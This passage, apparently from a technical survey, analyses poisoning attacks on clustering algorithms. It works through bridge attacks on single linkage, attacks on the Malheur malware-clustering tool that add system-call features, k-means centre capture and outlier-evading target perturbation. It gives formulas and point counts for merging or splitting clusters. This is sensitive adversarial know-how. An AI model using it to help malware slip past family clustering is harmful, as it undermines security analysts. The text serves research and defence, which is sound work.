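*Clustering Oligarchies* (Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2013) proves a general version of this for single linkage, complete linkage and average linkage, which uses the average distance between two clusters. For any degree of separation between the k original clusters, there are data sets in which adding k − 1 points forces all the original data into one cluster. In the proof, the added points are farther from the data and from each other than any two original points are. With ten clusters of equal size, nine such points would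 change whether the two points share a cluster in about 90 percent of all pairs. A distant point can similarly take over a k-means cluster, as *Robustness and Outliers* describes.

Biggio and colleagues require attack points to lie inside a box, which would rule out the point at 12. The box restricts an attacker less when there are many features, because its corners can then be far from all the data.

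In *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, Hennig (2008) proposed a robustness test that bears on both kinds of attack. It checks whether g added points can join clusters no matter how far apart the clusters are. For single linkage at a fixed cutoff, the gap formula shows that they cannot. If the analyst asks for two clusters instead, one sufficiently distant point is enough to join the original clusters.

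Fixing the number of clusters can make single linkage unstable even without an attacker. For example, suppose 100 points lie on a line, all 1 apart except for a gap of 1.1 in the middle. Single linkage with two clusters cuts the middle gap. Deleting a random point other than the first or last leaves a gap at least 2 wide, and the cut moves there. On average, about 25 points change cluster.

In *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of instability as the average change in the clusters when a random point is removed. They constructed data sets on which single linkage changes a great deal, but also showed that it changes little when the clusters are strong. It was stable on the real data set they tested. A bridge attack can still succeed on strong clusters because the attacker chooses where to put the new points.

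### The three poisoning experiments of 2013

Biggio and colleagues tested their poisoning attacks on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits. They gave the attacker perfect knowledge in every test and averaged the results over five runs, each with a new random sample.

| Data | Original points per run | Features | Clean clusters | Attack points | Most clusters allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
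| Banana-shaped | 80 | 2 | 4 | up to 20 (20%) | 50 |
| Malware | 475 | 6 | about 9 | up to 25 (5%) | 50 |
| Digits | 990 | 784 | 3 | up to 10 (1%) | 100 |

The percentages are the attacker's share of the data after the insertions. The banana-shaped data are artificial points that form curved groups in the plane. Biggio and colleagues set the number of initial clusters to four.

The malware experiment simplified a system by Perdisci, Ariu and Giacinto that groups malicious programs by their web traffic. The system clusters in two stages, coarse and fine, and Biggio and colleagues attacked only the coarse stage. They also replaced the system's usual algorithm with single linkage, as the two had given results of similar quality. The samples came from 1,000 distinct programs that several collection services gathered in March 2010.

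To get the clean malware clusters, the researchers tried between 2 and 25 clusters and kept the number with the best Davies-Bouldin index, which measures how spread out the clusters are and how close they lie to each other. Once the attack began, they switched to the closest-cut rule. A working system would have to apply its index to the poisoned data, so mergers could make up more of the damage there.

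The digit data were 330 images each of 0, 1 and 6, with one feature for each pixel in a 28 × 28 grid. For each digit, Biggio and colleagues averaged the images, kept the 700 closest to that average, and drew their samples from those. This produced three clean clusters to attack, but it removed the unusual handwriting that a real collection would contain.

The experiments compared five attack strategies. Random puts each attack point at a random position in the smallest box around the data. Random (Best) tries k − 1 random positions, where k is the current number of clusters, and keeps the most damaging one. The other three are the bridge attacks from the previous section.

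On the banana-shaped data, the three bridge attacks reached similar values of d_c and clearly beat both random strategies, though even Random did considerable damage. The number of clusters rose from 4 to between 7 and 14, depending on the attack. On the malware data, Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard) produced about 20 to 25 clusters, while Random changed nothing. The table shows Split and Merge at the end of each attack.

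| Attack | Banana Split | Banana Merge | Malware Split | Malware Merge | Digits Split | Digits Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random (Best) | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.31 | 33.9 | 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 | 1.22 | 2.76 | 1.12 | 33.9 | 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 | 1.21 | 2.41 | 1.10 | 34.0 | 1.02 |

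Five runs are too few to rank the methods with the closest scores. On the malware data, Soft has a Split of 2.76 (standard deviation 0.84) and Hard has 2.41 (standard deviation 0.73), so the difference could easily be chance. Soft differs much more clearly from Random, which scored exactly 1.00 in every run.

#### What the Split and Merge figures measure

The Split and Merge values in the table are consistent with averages over clusters, although the paper defines both as maximums. They cannot be maximums, because a maximum is a whole number in each run and five whole numbers cannot average 1.02. If they are averages, Split is the average number of final clusters that an original cluster occupies, and Merge is the average number of original clusters in a final cluster.

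Split times the number of original clusters should equal Merge times the number of final clusters, because both products count the pairs of original and final clusters that share points. For Bridge (Soft) on the malware data, nine original clusters and a Split of 2.76 give about 25 pairs. Dividing by the Merge of 1.12 gives about 22 final clusters, in line with the reported 20 to 25. The paper's discussion mentions three initial clusters at this point, which would give only about seven final clusters, so the "three" is probably a mistake.

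The same arithmetic shows that an attack with a lower Merge score can cause as much merging as one with a higher score. On the banana-shaped data, Bridge (Best) has 4 × 2.40 = 9.6 such cases over about 6.9 final clusters, an excess of 2.7. Bridge (Soft) has 15.4 cases over about 12.6 clusters, an excess of 2.8. The excess comes entirely from clusters that mix points of different origin. By this count, the two attacks caused about the same amount of merging, and Soft's Merge score is lower because its average includes more fragments.

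Biggio and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly splits the original clusters into smaller ones. Their figures support this for the cut they used. Under a fixed cutoff, the same bridge points would have merged clusters but could not have split any.

### How two images produced 100 clusters

The digit experiment gave the most extreme result. At 0.2 percent poison (two images among 990), the number of clusters rose from 3 to the maximum of 100. By the end of the attack, each digit was spread across about 34 clusters on average, and each cluster contained images of 1.02 different digits on average. The bridging attack's effect was almost entirely to split clusters. Biggio and colleagues describe the final clusters as almost pure and say that the attack failed to merge different digits.

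The averages for Bridge (Hard) suggest that only one or two of the 100 clusters mixed digits. Each of the three digits appears in 34 clusters on average, for a total of 3 × 34 = 102 appearances, two more than if every cluster were pure. The extra two could come from one cluster containing all three digits or from two clusters containing two digits each. Merge gives a cluster of one image the same weight as a cluster of 800, so it cannot be used to tell whether most of the images were in the mixed clusters.

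Given the cut rule, one large mixed cluster is the likelier explanation. The first two attack images looked like blends of 0 with 6 and of 1 with 6, so together they could join all three digits. Once all three are in one cluster, splitting off a single image correctly separates it from 660 images of other digits and wrongly separates it from 329 of its own, so d_c falls. With all 990 images in one cluster, d_c is 808. Splitting off 33 images of each digit, one at a time, lowers d_c to about 769 and raises the number of clusters to 100.

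If only the 0s and 6s had merged, separating one image from the merged cluster would correct 330 pairs and spoil 329, so it would gain almost nothing. This would explain why the count reached its ceiling by the second attack image. Later attack images tended to link 0s with other 0s and did not raise d_c further, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the ceiling.

A lower cut could also break the bridges, but it would probably split the clusters of individual digits too. Two images of the same digit differ in many pixels, so even close neighbours can be far apart. Suppose the gap between two digits is 6 and most links inside each digit are about 5 long. An image inserted halfway across replaces the gap with two steps of 3. Any cutoff low enough to break those steps also breaks most of the links inside the digits, leaving nearly every image in its own cluster.

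### Why random points fail in many dimensions

Random and Random (Best) had no effect on the digits, where every attack image formed its own cluster. To bridge a gap with one point, the attacker must place it within the cutoff distance of both clusters. The region where this is possible takes up a smaller share of the box as the number of features grows. A ball that just touches every side of a box fills 79 percent of it in two dimensions, 8 percent in six and 0.25 percent in ten. The banana-shaped data have two features, the malware data have six, and the digits have 784, which makes the share practically zero for the digits.

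Random images are also far from every digit. They are grey noise, while the pixels of a digit are mostly close to 0 or 1. The average squared difference between a random value and a pixel at 0 or 1 is 1/3, so if 500 pixels vary over their full range, a random image lies about √(500/3) ≈ 13 from every digit. In the obfuscation test, moving images by 3 to 4 was enough to link two digits.

An attacker who knows the data avoids this problem by averaging, pixel by pixel, the two images at the ends of a link. The result lies exactly halfway between them in any number of dimensions, and the gap formula does not contain the number of features. Random (Best) fails because a few dozen random tries are far too few to find such a point. It did find some in the malware data, which has only six features. Its Merge of 1.34 and Split of 1.00 there mean that about nine original clusters had become seven and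 none had been split.

Biggio and colleagues suggest that adding features protects clustering against random points but makes it much more vulnerable to crafted ones. The geometry explains why random points fail. The evidence for greater vulnerability to crafted points is weaker, because the three data sets also differ in sample size, number of clusters and the maximum number of clusters allowed. Settling the matter would require an experiment that varied only the number of features.

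### Hiding 3s among 6s

In the obfuscation test, the attacker moved each 3 towards the nearest 6. If a is the image of the 3 and b is that 6, the altered image is

a′ = a + α(b − a), with α = min(1, d_max/‖b − a‖)

so each 3 moves by the full permitted distance d_max or, if the nearest 6 is closer than that, lands exactly on it.

The cut rule again favoured the defender. For each value of d_max, the algorithm chose the cut closest to the clustering of the unaltered images, where the 3s had their own cluster. As the 3s approached the 6s, this rule kept some of the 3s separate by splitting their cluster into two or three pieces. It failed only at a d_max of about 3 to 4, where it left the three clusters that the attacker wanted.

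When the limit d_max exceeded 4, the images that had served as bridges moved too far towards the 6s, and the number of clusters rose to four again. This happened because this particular attack always moved every image as far as the limit allowed. The reversal gives the defender no general protection, since an attacker who may move images by up to 5 can still move them by 4 and get the better result.

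## Bridges made of real program behaviour: the attack on Malheur

Any grid of grey values is an image, so the attacker in the digit test could move a 3 part of the way towards a 6 and submit the result. A point part of the way between two programs, however, may not match any real program. If a feature is 1 for programs that deleted a file and 0 for those that didn't, the midpoint between one of each has the value 0.5, which no program can produce.

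The feature mapping turns a sample into a vector of numbers. An attack algorithm searches among vectors for the most damaging one, but the attacker has to submit a sample, and there may be no sample with that vector. Researchers call this the problem of inverting the feature mapping. Biggio and colleagues took it up in 2014, when they adapted their bridge attacks to Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by what it does when it runs. They describe this problem as the main difficulty that had not arisen in their earlier attacks.

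### From a program to a vector

Malware authors can cheaply disguise a program's code, for example by encrypting it, but the disguised variants still do much the same things once they run. Rieck, Trinius and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning*, describe how Malheur uses this to find families:

1. A sandbox, which is a closed test environment, runs the program and logs its system calls. These are requests to the operating system, such as a request to move a file.
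2. Malheur turns the log into a vector. Each feature stands for a sequence of q consecutive calls, known as a q-gram, and is 1 if the sequence occurs anywhere in the log and 0 if it doesn't. Malheur then scales the vector to length 1.
3. Hierarchical clustering groups the vectors.
4. Malheur assigns later samples to the cluster of their nearest neighbour, if that neighbour is close enough.

The log can include the details of each call, such as file names, but Biggio and colleagues kept only the type of call. They also set q to 1, so the vector records only which types of call a program made, not their order or number. This left 85 features in one of their data sets and 78 in the other.

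Malheur scales the vectors because logs vary in length, and without scaling, the vector for a long log would be far from nearly all the others. In one week of malware that Rieck and colleagues processed, the shortest log had 15 entries and the longest had 103,039.

Scaling also gives a simple formula for distance. If sample A has a features, sample B has b features and they share s of them, then

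d(A, B) = √(2 − 2s/√(ab))

Identical sets of features are 0 apart, and sets with nothing in common are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, however many features they have.

### Bridges that only add features

Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add features to an existing malware sample but not remove any, because removing a feature could make the program harmless, and analysts may not collect harmless programs. The attacker therefore cannot average two samples. Instead, the attack copies the sample with fewer features and adds features from the other until the new point is equally far from both.

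For two samples with the same number of features, the result is their union, which has every feature that either of them has. Suppose A and B have 10 features each and share 8, so they are 0.63 apart. Their union has 12 features and is 0.42 from each. At a cutoff of 0.49, the average that Biggio and colleagues used for the Malheur data, single linkage puts A and B in the same cluster only after the union is added.

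If A and B share only 5 features, they are 1.00 apart and their union lies 0.61 from each, so at the same cutoff of 0.49 the union forms its own cluster. A modified sample stays within 0.49 of the original only if the attacker increases its number of features by no more than 29 percent, so a sample with 10 features can gain two. Two bridge points, A with two features of B and B with two features of A, are also not enough, because they are 0.71 apart. If the attacker adds the union between them, the three points connect A to B in steps of 0.42, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.42.

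The table compares this with the gap formula for single linkage, which assumes the attacker can place points anywhere on the line between A and B. Both samples have 10 features, and the cutoff is 0.49.

| Shared features | Distance from A to B | Distance from each to the union | Points needed, any position | Points needed, adding features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
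| 5 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 2 | 6 |

The restriction makes bridges harder to build but does not prevent them. An attacker can always go from A to the union of A's and B's features one feature at a time, and from the union to B the same way. At a cutoff of 0.49, every step is short enough if both samples have at least four features. At 0.63, the average cutoff for the other data set, two features each are enough.

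Starting from the smaller sample matters when the sizes differ. Suppose one sample has 5 features, the other has 20, and they share 4, so the distance between them is 1.10. Adding the smaller sample's one unshared feature to the larger sample gives a point that is still 1.01 from the smaller sample. Adding six of the larger sample's unshared features to the smaller sample gives a point that is 0.81 from both.

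Biggio and colleagues warn that a candidate may sometimes lie farther from its two neighbours than they lie from each other. This cannot happen when features are either present or absent and the attacker starts from the smaller sample, A. Each feature added from B brings the candidate closer to B, and even the full union is no farther from A than B is. A candidate still fails if it lies beyond the cutoff, as the union did in the example with five shared features.

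### Two collections of malware

The first data set came from the Malheur project and contained 3,131 samples collected over three years up to August 2009. The reference set that Rieck and colleagues used to calibrate the tool was nearly the same size, with 3,133 samples from 24 families and at most 300 from any one family.

For the second, Biggio and colleagues collected 657 samples in 2013. They chose five of that year's ten most common detections according to the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, with 112 to 150 samples of each. They treated each detection name as a family, but two of the five names, which cover 249 samples, contain "Generic". Scanners may give such names to programs that are not closely related, so these two groups may not be real families.

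Biggio and colleagues split each data set at random into two halves and used one half to choose the cutoff. They then clustered the other half at that cutoff while adding more and more attack samples. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The average cutoff was 0.49 for the Malheur data and 0.63 for the newer data.

To choose the cutoff, they maximised the F-measure, which compares clusters with known families. Precision is the share of samples that belong to the most common family in their cluster. Recall is the share that are in the cluster holding most of their family. The F-measure combines the two:

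F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-measure is 1 for a perfect match. Merging all samples into one cluster still scores above 0, because every family is then entirely in one cluster and recall is 1. In the newer data, where the largest family makes up 23 percent of the samples, this merger would score about 0.37. In the reference set for Malheur, where the largest families make up under 10 percent each, it would score about 0.17. The same F-measure can therefore represent different amounts of damage in the two data sets.

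Their general description of the attack repeats the closest-cut rule of 2013, but in these experiments they set the cutoff using the clean half and kept it fixed during the attack. Added points can only merge clusters at a fixed cutoff, so the attack on Malheur reduced the number of clusters, whereas the attack on the digits had increased it.

### Results on the two data sets

Biggio and colleagues compared six strategies. Three were the 2013 bridge attacks, with candidates built in the new way. Random copied a random malware sample and added a random number of features, and Random (Best) again kept the most damaging of several attempts. F-measure (Best) tested the same candidates as Bridge (Best) but chose the one that lowered the F-measure most.

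The Malheur data formed 40 clusters before the attack. Bridge (Best) and F-measure (Best) reduced them to 5 when attack samples made up 2 percent of the data, and to a single cluster at 5 percent. Bridge (Soft) and Bridge (Hard) needed slightly more samples for similar results.

Half of this data set is about 1,565 samples, so 2 percent is about 32 attack samples, and these reduced the number of clusters by 35. A sample that joins two clusters reduces the number by only one. If the published figures are exact, some attack samples must have joined three or more clusters at once, like the point at the centre of the triangle in the section on single linkage.

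As with any single-linkage bridge, the attack does not necessarily need more samples as the collection grows. Rieck and colleagues processed a week of data that averaged 4,814 samples a day. If a day's samples formed the same 40 clusters with the same gaps, 32 attack samples would be about 0.7 percent of the total.

Random had no effect on either data set, because its samples ended up in clusters of their own. A sample that grows by more than 29 percent is farther than the cutoff of 0.49 even from the sample it was copied from. Random (Best) did only slightly better.

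The bridge attacks did about as well as F-measure (Best), the only one of these attacks that used the true families. An attacker therefore gains little from knowing which family each sample belongs to. Biggio and colleagues take this as a sign that their attacks would also work on other systems.

#### Why the attack stalled on the newer data

On the 2013 samples, the bridge attacks merged some clusters and then did no further damage. The candidates were too far from the clusters they were meant to join and formed clusters of their own. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of features may be partly responsible, because it gives the attacker fewer ways to change a sample. They propose studying whether defenders could make clustering more robust by restricting the features.

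The difference between 78 and 85 features seems too small to explain this. Whether a union can bridge two samples depends on how many features each has and how many they share, not on the total number of features. The higher cutoff should also have helped the attacker. For two samples of equal size, one union can close a gap of up to about 0.76 at a cutoff of 0.49, and up to about 1.05 at 0.63.

The remaining clusters were probably too far apart, or too different in size, for any single point to join them. Joining them would then take a chain of points, but the first point of a chain doesn't improve the score that Bridge (Best) uses to choose points. When candidates tie, the attack picks the one that leaves the fewest clusters and breaks any remaining ties at random. It may therefore start several chains without finishing any. An attack that completed one chain before starting another might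 have made further progress, but Biggio and colleagues did not test one.

Before it stalled, the attack had done more damage than the paper reported. Bridge (Best) reached a d_c of 250 on the test half. By the paper's own definition of d_c, this means the attack changed about 58 percent of all pairs, rather than the 250 pairs given in the paper. If the clean clusters matched the five families, merging them all into one cluster would give a d_c of about 293. On that assumption, the attack changed nearly three quarters as many pairs as a complete merger would have.

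### What the set-up gave the attacker

Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker perfect knowledge, as in 2013, including the exact samples in the test half. They also simplified Malheur in several ways.

The most important change was to the clustering. As Rieck and colleagues describe it, Malheur first picks a small set of prototypes, typical samples chosen so that every other sample lies within a set radius of one of them. It then groups the prototypes by complete linkage, rather than running single linkage on all the samples, and puts every other sample in the cluster of its nearest prototype. It also sets aside very small clusters until more samples arrive.

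A bridge has much less effect on this version. If an attack sample lies within the radius of an existing prototype, it does not become a prototype and does not affect which clusters merge. If it does become one, complete linkage still never groups two prototypes that are farther apart than the cutoff. Two samples in one cluster can therefore be no farther apart than the cutoff plus twice the radius. An attacker might still rearrange parts of clusters or affect the choice of prototypes, but a chain of short steps cannot join two distant families.

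Defenders would lose little by using the published version of Malheur, which clusters with prototypes. In Rieck and colleagues' tests on the reference set, this method reached an F-measure of 0.95, about the same as ordinary hierarchical clustering, while the prototypes made up only 2.9 percent of the samples. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes act as a kind of complete-linkage step and would require a substantially different attack, which they left for later. They therefore showed that single linkage on Malheur's vectors is easy to poison, but not that Malheur is easy to poison with its prototypes switched on.

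Using single calls instead of longer sequences also made the attack simpler. Rieck and colleagues found that sequences of two calls gave the best prototypes. With these, the attacker cannot always add one feature without affecting others, because one extra call can create or break several sequences. Biggio and colleagues reply that earlier work had shown that attackers can produce artificial sequences of system calls, especially malware authors, who control everything their program does. This is plausible, but the experiments don't measure how many more attack samples longer sequences would require. Biggio and colleagues also don't report rerunning a modified program in the sandbox to confirm that it produced the intended vector.

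The attacker also knew the cutoff. Biggio and colleagues answer that a real attacker could estimate it, deliberately guess low and use more samples. When features are either present or absent, the guess can only go so low, because adding one feature to a sample with 10 moves it by 0.31. If the cutoff is below that, an attacker cannot build a bridge from such a sample by adding features. But a defender who lowered the cutoff that far would also separate variants of the same malware that differ by a single type of call.

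In their conclusion, Biggio and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the clustering algorithm, so a defender can hardly fix it by changing the features. For single linkage, counting the points needed to form a chain supports this argument, since restricting the features only raises the number an attacker needs. Other clustering algorithms don't necessarily have the same weakness, and Biggio and colleagues limit their warning to "some" clustering algorithms.

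The experiments may also have understated the harm, because they covered only one round of clustering. Malheur can work day by day, comparing new samples with the prototypes of known clusters and then clustering only the samples that match none. If an attack merged two families on one day, Malheur would keep assigning new samples from both families to the merged cluster.

### Malware clustering since 2014

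*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes the Malheur attack as one of the first poisoning attacks in the malware field, then turns to attacks on detectors that learn from labelled examples. In *Malware Clustering in the Wild*, a survey of the field, Raguvir S, Li and colleagues (2026) call malware designed to evade clustering an emerging concern. They list the effect of such malware on clustering algorithms, including deliberate poisoning, as a direction for future research.

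Common practice has moved away from the set-up that Biggio and colleagues attacked. According to Raguvir S and colleagues, k-means is now the most widely used algorithm for clustering malware, although hierarchical and density-based methods have become more common since about 2020. Many systems also no longer run the programs they cluster. *Applying Graph Analysis for Unsupervised Fast Malware Fingerprinting* (2025) uses static analysis, which examines only the file, because sandboxes need a lot of computing power and may reveal only part of what a program can do. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (Thein, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2025) clusters similarity hashes, short codes that are alike when the files are alike.

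Mocko, Ševcech and Chudá (2025), in *Clustering Malware at Scale*, compared four algorithms on two large public data sets and a private one with 9.6 million training samples. K-means gave the best result on all three. On Bodmas, a public set of 134,435 files with 581 malware families, k-means with 2,000 clusters scored 92.5 percent on homogeneity, which reaches 100 percent when every cluster contains only one family or only harmless files. Mocko and colleagues accept that families will be spread over several clusters and care more that each cluster is pure. An attack that mixes families would therefore be a more serious problem for such a system than one that splits them.

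Hierarchical clustering did worse and often ran out of memory on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory. Mocko and colleagues therefore ran it on part of the data and trained a classifier to assign the rest. Sampling the data could also break a bridge by chance. A random tenth of the data would include all three points of a three-point chain only about once in a thousand times. The attacker would have to submit many near-copies of each point to make up for this.

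The feature-mapping problem is also harder in these newer systems. The public data sets describe each file by 2,381 features, including how often each byte value occurs and which functions the file imports. Mocko and colleagues removed some of these and compressed the rest to 10 numbers before clustering. To use a bridge point in those 10 dimensions, an attacker would have to find original feature values that compress to it, then produce a working file with those values. One change to a file can alter many of its features at once, so the attacker cannot set them one by one as in the Malheur experiments.

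K-means also has no closest-pair rule that a bridge could exploit. To change its clusters, an attacker has to move their centres.

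## Moving k-means centres without creating an outlier

A k-means centre is the average of the points in its cluster, so adding one point to a cluster of n moves the centre by only 1/(n + 1) of its distance from the new point.

Suppose two tight clusters have 50 points each and their centres are 10 apart. A point added halfway between them is 5 from each centre, so whichever cluster takes it, that centre moves by 5/51, or about 0.1. The boundary between two k-means clusters lies halfway between their centres, so it moves by about 0.05, and only points within that distance of the old boundary can change cluster. The same added point would make single linkage with a cutoff of 6 put all 100 original points in one cluster.

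Adding more midpoints doesn't help. Putting two tight groups of a and b points in one cluster, with a distance d between the groups, adds

ab/(a + b) × d²

to the total squared distance that k-means tries to minimise. However many points the attacker piles up at the midpoint, the pile adds less than 1,250 if it joins one of the clusters. Merging the two real clusters, so that the pile can have its own centre, adds 2,500. The best two-way grouping therefore never merges them.

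### Capturing a centre with distant points

A distant pile works better. Let the two tight clusters have n points each and lie a distance D apart, and let the attacker place m points together at a distance L from the nearer cluster. The analyst asks for two clusters. If the pile joins the nearer cluster, the total is nmL²/(n + m). If the pile takes a centre of its own and the real clusters merge, the total is nD²/2. The merger is cheaper when

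L > D√((n + m)/(2m))

With n = 50 and D = 10, one point must be more than 50.5 away, and ten points more than 17.3 away. Ackerman and colleagues note that a single outlier can force clusters to merge if the attacker can place it arbitrarily far away. The formula gives the distance required in this simple case.

The number of attack points needed grows with cluster size. If the attacker can place points no farther away than 2D, the formula requires m to be greater than n/7, or eight points for clusters of 50 and 715 for clusters of 5,000. A bridge across a given gap needs the same number of points regardless of cluster size.

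The formula describes the best possible grouping, but k-means may stop at a worse one, depending on its starting centres. The table shows how far away the attack points must be for n = 50 and D = 10.

| How k-means runs | One attack point | Ten attack points |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best grouping | 50.5 | 17.3 |
| Starts from the centres of the clean clusters | 510 | 60 |
| Starts from the two points that are farthest apart | 10 | 10 |

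The attack is much harder if the analyst restarts from the old centres. Starting from distant points makes it easier, because one starting centre then sits on the attacker's pile. Ackerman and colleagues proved more generally that k-means with distant starting centres can change radically when someone adds a few points, even if the clusters are well separated, and that random starting centres make it much more robust on such data.

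They also proved a guarantee for the best k-means grouping when all the data, including the attacker's, fit in a space of diameter 1. Suppose that N clean points form k clusters no wider than s, that points in different clusters are always more than α times as far apart as any two points in the same cluster, and that no cluster holds more than a share β of the points. If the attacker adds m points, the share of clean pairs whose grouping changes is at most

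(8/α²)(1 + 4m/(Ns²)) + 2kβ²

For two equal clusters, the last term alone is 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. It becomes useful with many clusters. With 20 equal clusters, s = 0.02, α = 30 and one attack point per thousand clean ones, at most about 20 percent of the pairs can change. Merging all 20 clusters would change about 95 percent, so the guarantee rules that out, but it does not rule out merging a few.

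The box that Biggio and colleagues impose on feature values also limits this attack. No point in the smallest box around two tight clusters is farther than D/√2 from the nearer one, which is always below the threshold in the formula. Real clusters have width, which enlarges the box and may let the attacker place a point beyond the threshold. But an analyst can easily spot a point that lies five times as far away as the clusters are from each other and delete it before clustering. Trimmed k-means, covered in a later section, can leave out such points automatically.

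### The suspicion-free attack

Chhabra and colleagues designed an attack to avoid this problem and published it in April 2020 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. The attacker alters one point, the target, enough to move the boundary between two clusters and produce spill-over samples, but not so much that the target looks like an outlier.

It grew out of an attack that Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra tested on handwritten digits in *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (2019). The earlier attack added the same noise to about 1 percent of the points, all near the boundary. It limited the size of the noise but did not check for outliers.

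The earlier attack had probably already caused spill-over. When x of n points switch between two clusters, the clustering distance d_c satisfies d_c² = 2x(n − x). In an example with 5,000 artificial points, the attack altered 50 and reached a d_c of 730.87, which corresponds to 54 points switching. At least four unaltered points must therefore have switched, although the paper doesn't mention this.

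#### Threat model and search

In the 2020 paper, the attacker sees the data but not the algorithm, and has only an inexact version of the distance measure. Chhabra and colleagues consider access to such a measure a weak assumption, because an attacker can learn it by observing how the defender's system groups points. The attacker may change each feature j of the target by at most Δⱼ. The attack handles two clusters at a time and has five steps:

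1. Cluster the clean data, and choose one cluster to lose points and another to gain them.
2. Find the centre of the gaining cluster. The target is the point of the losing cluster that is closest to this centre.
3. Add a trial change to the target, within the limit for each feature.
4. Rerun the clustering on the whole altered data set and calculate d_c.
5. Repeat with other changes, and keep the one with the highest d_c.

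Chhabra and colleagues describe the target as the point of its cluster nearest the boundary. This is only approximately true, because a point far to one side can be close to the boundary but still a long way from the other centre.

With two clusters, d_c rises as more points switch, until half of them have. Because d_c changes only in jumps, Chhabra and colleagues used a search that needs no derivatives. The search first tries changes spread evenly over the permitted range and fits a smooth surface to their scores. It then uses the surface to choose the next trial, and refits the surface after each result. They report that this worked much better than a genetic algorithm or simulated annealing and depended less on the choice of settings.

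#### Depth as a test for outliers

To set the limits Δⱼ, the attacker needs a definition of an outlier. Chhabra and colleagues start from Mahalanobis depth, which for a point x in a data set with mean x̄ and covariance matrix Σ is

D(x) = 1 / (1 + (x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄))

The covariance matrix describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the depth is 1/(1 + z²), where z is the number of standard deviations between the point and the mean. A low depth indicates an outlier: the depth is 1 at the mean, 0.2 at two standard deviations and 0.1 at three.

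This measure fails when the data contain separate clusters. The midpoint between two equal clusters is the mean of the whole data set, so it gets the highest possible depth even though no other points are near it. (Chhabra and colleagues describe its depth as very small, which appears to be a mistake.) To handle separate clusters, they calculate the depth within each one and add the results. The table shows this sum for two clusters with one feature, a standard deviation of 1 and centres 10 apart.

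| Position of the point | Depth for clusters |
|---|---|
| At the centre of a cluster | 1.01 |
| Two standard deviations from a centre, towards the other cluster | 0.22 |
| Halfway between the clusters | 0.08 |
| 50.5 beyond a cluster, on the line through both centres | 0.0007 |

If both clusters follow a normal distribution, a tenth of their points have a depth below about 0.28. The midpoint and the distant point both have depths far below that.

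The covariance matrix may also have no inverse when the data have many features, as with 400 images of 784 pixels each. Chhabra and colleagues therefore use the coordinate-wise min-Mahalanobis depth. They calculate the depth for clusters on each feature separately and keep the lowest value. The attacker chooses the limits so that the altered target scores above the 0.1 quantile of the data. A defender who uses the same measure would then have to discard at least the lowest-scoring tenth of the data to remove the target.

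### The spill-over theorem

Chhabra and colleagues support the attack with a theorem about k-means. According to the theorem, if a data set is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the clusters, an attacker can alter a well-chosen point without making it an outlier, so that there "may exist" another point that changes cluster. The separability condition adds nothing, because k-means with two centres always divides the data with a flat boundary halfway between the centres.

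Let c₁ be the centre of the losing cluster, which has n₁ points, and let c₂ be the centre of the gaining cluster. The proof uses a point x in the losing cluster for which the angle at c₁ between the directions to x and to c₂ is at most 90 degrees. Such a point exists because the points of a cluster cannot all lie on one side of their average.

The attacker then moves x exactly onto c₂. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that x is not an outlier there. This is correct by their depth measure, but the centre of a ring-shaped cluster may be far from every real point, and the average of many images is blurry. The attack in their experiments also differs from this procedure. It searches within the limits Δⱼ, which may prevent the target from reaching c₂.

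Placing a point at c₂ leaves that centre where it was. The losing cluster's centre moves away from x, to a new position c₁′, by

c₁ − c₁′ = (x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1)

Next, the proof takes another point y of the losing cluster for which the angle at c₁ between the directions to x and to y is also at most 90 degrees. Let α now be the amount by which y's squared distance to c₂ exceeds its squared distance to c₁. The proof then requires

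α ≤ ‖c₁ − c₁′‖² + 2⟨y − c₁, c₁ − c₁′⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. This condition holds exactly when y is at least as close to c₂ as to the moved centre c₁′. In other words, y must lie in the strip between the old boundary and the new one. The proof doesn't show that the strip contains any point.

The strip is narrow when clusters are large. With 50 points per cluster, centres 10 apart and a target near the boundary, c₁ moves by about 0.1 and the strip is about 0.05 wide. If the points of each cluster follow a normal distribution along the line between the centres, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the strip contains about 0.11 points on average, so it would be empty in most such data sets. Larger clusters don't change this average, because the strip gets narrower as the points get denser.

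If the strip contains a point y, the proof reaches a contradiction. K-means cannot end with only x moved from the original clusters, because y would then be in the wrong one. Something else must change, but y need not end up in the other cluster, because both centres move again once several points switch.

#### An example with eleven points

Spill-over can also happen when the strip is empty. For example, k-means is used to split eleven points on a line into two clusters, with one point at 0, two at 6 and eight at 10. The attacker moves one point from 6 to 10. The table shows the total squared distance for the two best groupings before and after the move.

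| Grouping | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and any 6s together, 10s apart | 24 | 18 |
| 0 alone, everything else together | 25.6 | 14.4 |

The best grouping puts both 6s with 0 before the change, but puts the untouched 6 with the 10s afterwards. This changes nine of the 45 pairs among the ten untouched points.

The theorem doesn't cover this case. The centre of the losing cluster moves from 4 to 3, so the boundary moves from 7 to 6.5, and the untouched point at 6 is not between the old and new boundaries. It switches clusters because the two groupings already had almost the same total. Ackerman and colleagues point out that adding a single point to such data sets can change the clustering.

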